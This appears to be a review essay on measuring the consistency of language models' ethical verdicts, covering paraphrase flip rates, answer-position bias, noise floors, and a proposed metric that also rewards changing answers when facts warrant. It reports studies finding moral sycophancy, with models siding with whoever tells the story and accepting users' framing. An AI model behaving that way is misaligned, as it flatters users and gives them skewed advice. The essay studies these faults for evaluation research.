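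In 46% of the written reasoning, they also found signs that the model was checking its conclusion. Posts on which the models checked themselves in all three formats got the same verdict across formats 38% of the time, compared with 76% for posts with no checking. The harder dilemmas probably caused both the checking and the changes in verdict, since different models tended to check themselves on the same posts.

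Madur's results are more favourable. Each of the five models he tested gave matching answers on at least nine of the ten paraphrased pairs, whether reasoning was on or was turned off or down. He concludes that recent models are substantially more robust to paraphrase than earlier work would have predicted.

Ten pairs are too few to support so strong a conclusion. Across the five models there were 48 matches out of 50 without reasoning and 46 with it, but all five saw the same ten pairs, so these are not 50 independent tests. The change rates, 4% and 8%, are about what van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for surface edits. Neither result rules out much larger changes under a different test.

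Across Madur's full set of 100 scenarios, switching reasoning on changed 1% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes are noise, because repeated runs of the same prompt disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. With reasoning on, Claude used an average of 33 tokens per answer and Qwen 2,639, so Claude's stability may only show that it hardly reasoned.

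The same models did slightly worse when Madur changed a person's nationality, age or other characteristics. Each of ten cases had three versions. Without reasoning, DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten cases, GPT-5.5 and Qwen on two, and Claude and Gemini on one. With reasoning, all five were inconsistent on one. It is encouraging that three models improved with reasoning, but they did so by only one or two cases each.

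### A contradiction rate of 78%

*Incoherent by Design?* reports the most alarming figure in this literature, with contradiction rates ranging from zero to 78%. It tested three fairly small open-weight models (Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B), so its results provide little evidence about leading models.

Each model answered 36 prompts, which combined four scenarios, three ethical schools and three variants. The researchers converted the answers into logical statements, with help from Gemini, and checked for conflicts between the three answers for each scenario and school. Those answers form three pairs, so a model's conflict rate for one scenario and school can only be 0, 33%, 67% or 100%. The 78% is the three models' average on one scenario under one school, or seven conflicting pairs out of nine. The rates in the tables work out to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs across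 the whole study, or about 18%. Llama had ten of them, GPT-OSS had five, and Mistral, the smallest model, had the fewest, with four.

The variants can change which action is being judged, so they are not paraphrases. In the scenario behind the 78%, a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. The first prompt describes this lie as a violation of a universal duty to tell the truth and ends with "Is this morally correct?" The second describes telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect her, and ends with the same question. "This" refers to the lie in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second, so somebody with a settled view should approve in one case and disapprove in the other.

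Some of the conflicts also aren't contradictions in the ordinary sense. In one published example, Llama's first answer was that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and its second was that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. The researchers counted these as a conflict because the logical statements "do not completely align", but many people would say both in the same conversation. The study shows that the emphasis of small models' answers shifts when a prompt argues for one side, but the 78% can't be compared with a flip rate for paraphrases.

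### Why success on one test predicts little about another

A model can keep 92% of its verdicts after surface edits but lose a quarter of them after a retelling if the retelling changes its probabilities more. Suppose it favours one verdict by 80% to 20%. If replacing a few words lowers the log-odds of that verdict by 0.3, its probability falls to 75% and the model's usual answer stays the same. If retelling the story lowers them by 1.5, the probability falls to 47% and the usual answer changes. Rewording is the easiest of these tests because it usually changes the probabilities least. *Jagged Judges* (2026), which tests models that judge arguments, therefore measures stability under repetition, trivial edits and reordering first, then uses the result as a baseline for its tests of a single challenge and of sustained pressure.

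Whether a model changes its answer depends on the dilemma's difficulty as well as the size of the push. *Am I the Asshole?* posts and the dilemmas in the Google DeepMind conversations often have no clear answer, so a moderate push can be enough to change the model's. When a model has a strong preference, its moral choices can be unusually stable. In *ABHBench* (2026), which tests moral decisions by models acting as agents, reordering affected every model's moral choices less than its other choices, and most models were also more certain of their moral choices.

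The steadiest model on one test is often not the steadiest on another, so consistency depends on more than the push and the difficulty. Of the models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, GPT-4.1 was the most repeatable but also the most affected by moving the instructions. Claude Opus 4.6's answers changed with the order of the reasons but not with the user's opinion. Models also seem to learn these kinds of steadiness separately. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that training that halved flips caused by presentation did not reduce sycophancy.

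Rewording scores would be poor predictors even without these differences, because recent models score almost the same on rewording tests and differ only on harder ones. In one study, surface rewording changed 7.1% to 8.2% of answers, depending on the model. In another, answers matched across paraphrases nine to ten times out of ten.

The harder tests show that large chat-tuned models still change their ethical answers when the narration, format or conversation changes. But these tests mostly use large proprietary models, and none compares a base model with its chat-tuned version or two sizes of model from the same open family. Small or base models might do much worse on the same tests, in which case larger and chat-tuned models would still be more consistent. Running the retold posts and the two-message conversations on the small and large Llama, Gemma and Qwen models from the OMIT study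 would be an inexpensive way to find out.

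## What a consistency score leaves out

Suppose a model keeps its answer to 90% of moral dilemmas when someone rewords them. To conclude that its ethical judgment is robust, we need several more assumptions, each of which is false for at least some models. The model must be responding to the dilemma and not to the layout of the prompt. Whatever made its answers consistent must also have improved its judgment. Its inconsistent answers must not be concentrated in the area where people rely on it. The answers it keeps must be defensible, and it must change them when the facts warrant it.

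### Labels and positions

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used the Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a self-driving car must kill one group or another. When they changed the labels for the two outcomes from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", all four chat-tuned models in the test changed many of their choices, even though the outcomes themselves stayed the same.

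| Model | New labels | Outcomes change places | Five smaller edits (average) | Same choice in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 53% | 52% | 44% | 0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 38% | 78% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 36% | 43% | 31% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 20% | 19% | 12% | 12.6% |

The first three columns of figures show the share of choices that changed. The smaller edits altered the punctuation around the cases or the wording of the instructions. Their averages are calculated from the published rates.

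Some of these changes are noise, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.6. The mildest edit gives a rough idea of how many. It changed 6% of Mistral's choices, so noise can't explain most of Mistral's 38%. It changed 11% of the 70-billion-parameter model's choices, so noise probably accounts for no more than about half of that model's 20%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, even the mildest edit changed 28%, so new labels may have added little.

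Mistral's results show that a model can seem consistent because it favors one position on the page. On the five smaller edits, Mistral changed slightly fewer choices than the far larger Llama 3.1. When the two outcomes swapped places, it changed 78% of its choices, because it was mostly picking a position. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for a particular label, but that doesn't fit their own figures. Swapping only the labels changed 10% of Mistral's choices, whereas a model that followed a label would have changed nearly all of them.

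The four kinds of edit in the survey by Delaflor and colleagues all leave the options in the same order, so a model with Mistral's habit could have scored well on it. Samway and colleagues avoid this problem by swapping the options and giving a consistency score of 0 to any model that always picks "A" or always picks "B".

A model's preference for one answer label can override even an easy choice. Oh and Demberg replaced the dilemmas with a choice between killing a group of people and sparing them. With the "Case" labels, Llama 2 spared them 90% of the time on average. With letters, it spared them 51% of the time, about chance, because it tended to answer "(B)" whatever "(B)" stood for. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 spared them 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with letters, so it could follow the instructions, and its instability was largely confined to real dilemmas.

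A model's habit of picking the answer in a certain position can also look like a moral preference. In about three quarters of the pets-versus-humans dilemmas that Takemoto generated for a 2024 Moral Machine study, choosing "Case 1" meant sparing the pets, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to value pets more than humans. Oh and Demberg found similar imbalances for age, sex and other features, and rebalanced the dilemmas before running most of their tests.

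### Fewer flips without better judgment

Training can also raise a consistency score without improving a model's moral judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports this result from an experiment at Google DeepMind on whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well.

The training started with Gemma 4 4B, a small chat-tuned model, and 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program checked that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight arguments at a time about a dilemma, all from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared the arguments in pairs, in both orders, and chose the better one. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to write arguments like the winning ones.

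The researchers tested the trained model on other material: ambiguous dilemmas with the options in both orders, posts from people asking for advice, and fables whose moral the model had to pick from five candidates. To measure moral sycophancy, they described each conflict from both sides and counted how often the model agreed with whoever was telling the story. They also tested the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt, chosen either at random or to target the faults being studied.

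| | Before training | After training | Untrained, random examples | Untrained, targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order flips on ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

Training more than halved the order flips, but sycophancy hardly changed, the model accepted users' framing more often, and it got fewer fables right. The framing figures are the least certain because the models scored their own replies. By their own scoring, 5% of the replies from before training accepted the user's framing. A larger model's scoring of the same replies put the figure at 54%, though its scores also showed an increase after training.

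The model mainly learned to write more decisively. When it compared its own arguments, it preferred those with more words like "must" and "should", and it came to use more of them. Its advice also became blunter, and the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. The researchers suggest, but have not yet tested, that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict takes its premises from the easiest source, the user's own account.

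Training didn't make the model more consistent on every task. When it had to choose the better of two human-written arguments, their order changed its choice in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% after. Adding random examples to the prompt also increased the number of clear-cut scenarios that the untrained model declared impossible to resolve, from 5 to 103 of 587.

The researchers used one small model and ran each version of the training only once. Fable accuracy fell by just 3 points, and finding the moral of a fable is a different skill from advising someone, so these results don't show that consistency makes judgment worse. But anyone who had looked only at order flips would have thought the model's moral judgment had improved a great deal.

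A larger model can also be much more consistent while agreeing with people only slightly more often. The same study used Gemma models with 4 billion and 31 billion parameters to judge 15,000 pairs of arguments whose quality people had already rated. The smaller model did not choose the same argument in both orders for 33.5% of the pairs, compared with 10.7% for the larger one. On the pairs where each model did choose consistently, the smaller model agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time and the larger one 80.4%.

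That comparison understates how much size improved accuracy, because the large judge settled many pairs that the small one could not, and those pairs were probably harder. If we count each unsettled pair as a coin toss, the small judge is right about 69% of the time and the large one about 77%. An 8-point gain is useful, but it is much smaller than the threefold improvement that the flips suggest.

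### Where the failures fall

Two models could each change 7 of their 70 answers on a test with ten dilemmas in each of seven fields. One might change a single answer in every field, while the other changes only medical answers, seven out of ten. Both would be 90% consistent, but the second would be a poor choice for a hospital. If seven changes fell at random among the 70 dilemmas, they would all land in medicine about once in ten million tries, so the second model's pattern would not be due to chance.

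Ten dilemmas per field are enough to catch only an extreme failure, such as seven changed answers out of ten. The 95% Wilson interval for that result runs from 40% to 89%, while the interval for one change out of ten runs from 2% to 40%. Measuring a change rate of 10% to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 dilemmas per field.

Oh and Demberg had enough dilemmas to look for such differences, with about 1,000 for each of six features. The dilemmas in each set differed in only one feature, such as whether the potential victims were men or women. They counted a dilemma as unstable unless the model made the same choice under all three prompts. The choices of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were unstable in 16% of the dilemmas between humans and pets, 22% of those between more and fewer lives, 45% of those about social status, 59% of those about age or fitness, and 70% of those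 about gender. Random choices would be unstable 75% of the time, so the model's choices about gender were almost as unstable as random ones.

Guessing may be right when the choice is between a man and a woman, since many people would say that a self-driving car should not favor either. A model that has no preference but must choose has to go by something else. When GPT-4o was indifferent between a car and a sum of money, for example, it picked whichever came first. Inconsistent choices between humans and pets are harder to excuse, though nearly half of them came from one format that printed "Case 2" above "Case 1". Without that format, the average flip rate falls from 16% to 10%. An overall flip rate would combine these contradictory choices with the arbitrary ones.

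An average also doesn't show whether users can rely on a model every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 tasks that are easy for people and unrelated to ethics, such as counting the coffee mugs that aren't steaming in a picture. The tasks come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96–98% of single tries. When they had to get all four variants right, four times each, their average success rate was 85.8%.

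Small differences between models grew under this stricter standard. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 97.8% to 91.2% on single tries, but by 92.4% to 63.0% when all sixteen answers had to be right. The second pair of figures can't be calculated from the first. If errors were independent, a model that is right 91.2% of the time would get sixteen in a row only 23% of the time. Opus did much better than that because its errors were concentrated in particular tasks.

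Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that some model had failed, so the drop would be smaller on easy questions in general. Oh and Demberg's results show a similar gap for moral choices, though. Their edits changed an average of 16% of the large Llama model's choices with "Case" labels and 25% with letters, but the model made the same choice in all 16 formats in only one dilemma out of eight.

### Consistently wrong

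A model can also be consistent by giving the same wrong answer every time. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions about science, reading and general knowledge, with six wordings of nearly every question. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters, but −0.51 among smaller models, where the more consistent models tended to be less accurate.

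Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat an answer because they barely understand the question, but say this doesn't explain why the models that change their answers least are also the most often wrong. In their results, four of the weakest models, including Falcon 7B and the much smaller Bloom 560M, have the same accuracy on all six tests, to the nearest percentage point: 22%, 25%, 23%, 27%, 22% and 25%. Two others differ from them by one point on one test. Models this different are unlikely to get matching scores by reading the questions. More likely, they gave the same option number every time and were right whenever that option happened to be correct. The rewordings kept the options in the same order, so a model that did this would be perfectly consistent.

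Such a model is easy to spot on questions with an answer key, because its accuracy is no better than chance. Contested moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the same habit could give a small model a high score for ethical consistency. If anything, this makes the claim about size harder to test, because some small models that look consistent may not be answering the question at all.

### When the answer should change

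A model that answers "no" to every question passes any rewording test, but its frame-consistent rate is zero. A model that understands the question but ignores a relevant new fact is harder to detect.

Sauter and Schirmer also tried their three kinds of edit, such as making the victims close to the reader, on 22 chat-tuned models. They averaged each model's choices over three forms of the question, both orders of the options and ten repeats, which removed most of the influence of layout and chance. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than older ones, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more.

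Most of the edits in the 24-model survey could justify a new answer, but a model gets a better consistency score by keeping its original one. The proprietary models' higher scores may therefore partly reflect a failure to adjust their answers when the edits call for it.

A model that agrees with people on the original dilemmas won't necessarily respond as they do when the circumstances change. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the people surveyed on 65% of the unedited dilemmas, while OpenHermes, a tuned version of Mistral 7B, agreed on only 35%. But when an edit described suffering or spelled out benefits, OpenHermes's answers shifted more like people's than GPT-4o-mini's did. The correlations behind this comparison are rough because there were only 20 dilemmas, but they don't suggest that one kind of agreement leads to the other.

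Models sometimes miss a change in a question. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model had overlooked an altered detail and either solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. A published moral dilemma could cause the same mistake. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* changed the names, formatting and wording of a published insider-trading scenario but kept the decision the same. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the illegal trade in 27,000 trials.

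The study suggests that the models may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or that their training may have taught them to recognise this scenario. Rewording the scenario again is unlikely to show which explanation is right. A better test would make the trade legal, for instance by having the newspapers publish the tip before the model acts on it. A model that still refused would probably be reacting to the familiar story.

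A model that gives the same verdicts when questions are reworded may still act against them or abandon them when a user argues back, and rewording tests also don't measure these failures.

### The case for judging reasonableness

If consistency is not enough, researchers can check models' answers against people's. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 75% compared verdicts with a reference answer of some kind. 41%, including some of the same papers, measured consistency, and 15% tested whether verdicts fell within acceptable limits.

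Snoswell and colleagues think reference answers are the wrong target for most moral problems, because reasonable people disagree about these problems and combining many people's judgments can produce verdicts that contradict one another. They would instead expect a model to be reasonable, as people in a diverse society expect of each other. A reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats morally similar cases alike, and makes only the kinds of mistake that a reasonable person might make.

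On this view, consistency is one part of a larger standard, and the other parts cover problems that a flip rate doesn't measure. A model that always recommended the cruel option would fall outside the acceptable range, and one that always said "no" would struggle to give adequate reasons. The standard still includes consistency because people can cooperate with someone they disagree with if they can predict how that person will respond to reasons.

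Grading a model's ethical answers directly requires somebody to decide which verdicts are acceptable and which reasons are adequate. Panels of people are expensive, and a language model acting as judge would need the same competence that the test is meant to establish. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) use this problem to argue for consistency tests in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. Two people may disagree about whether to report a friend's theft but agree that the colour of the friend's coat is irrelevant. A researcher can therefore change the colour and see whether the model's answer changes, without settling which answer is right.

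Kilov and colleagues applied this idea to 1,000 short moral cases generated by language models. They added irrelevant details, unrelated stories or old chat logs, and asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of each case with and without the additions. They measured how similar in meaning the two lists were, with a maximum score of 1. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, sometimes scored no higher than the unrelated lists, so the measure can detect failure.

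Scoring higher than unrelated cases is a weak test, though, because a model could overlook an important feature and still produce a list closer to its original one than to a list for an unrelated case. The additions did change how many features most models listed, and Kilov and colleagues concede that their measure may be too coarse to detect a moral difference. They also call invariance "necessary but not sufficient", because a model that gave the same generic list for every case would get a perfect score. Their comparison with unrelated cases would reveal that problem, since those lists would also match, but it might not reveal a milder version.

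Even the word "necessary" needs a qualification, since a model that finds two options equally good can choose differently each time without contradicting itself.

### What a sound report would contain

A study of ethical robustness should report a noise floor, counted by the same rule as its flip rates, and separate results for each domain and each kind of edit. It should also describe the edits precisely enough for others to repeat them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's instructions for a trivial edit are a good example. They require exactly one irrelevant change, such as to the weather or a minor hobby, forbid changes to relationships, intentions or outcomes, and limit the edit to a tenth of the text.

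Refusals should be counted separately. Oh and Demberg discarded answers that didn't pick a case, which removed 20% of Llama 2's replies to the original prompt. They left out the 13-billion-parameter version entirely because it nearly always replied that it couldn't choose, although they regard that as the ideal response. Their results therefore omit a model that may have been very consistent. Kelly and colleagues handle refusals better, counting them as failures but also showing how the score would change if they counted as successes. Claude Opus 5.5's score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4%, so readers can see how much the rule affects the result.

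Finally, the study needs controls that should change the answer. Researchers could agree beforehand on a fact that settles each dilemma against the model's original choice. If the question is which of two patients should get the last ventilator and the model picks the first, the new fact might be that the first patient has recovered and no longer needs it. People who disagree about the dilemma can still agree about that. With $y_i$ as the original choice between two options, $y'_i$ as the choice after an irrelevant edit and $y''_i$ as the choice after the decisive fact, the share of dilemmas on which a model does both things right is

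$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y'_i=y_i]\,\mathbf{1}[y''_i\neq y_i]$$

Three imaginary models show how this differs from an ordinary consistency score. The last row assumes that the two kinds of success are independent.

| Model | Keeps its choice after an irrelevant edit | Changes it after a decisive fact | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "no" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% |
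| Usually steady and attentive | 90% | 80% | 72% |

An ordinary rewording test would rank the model that always says "no" first.
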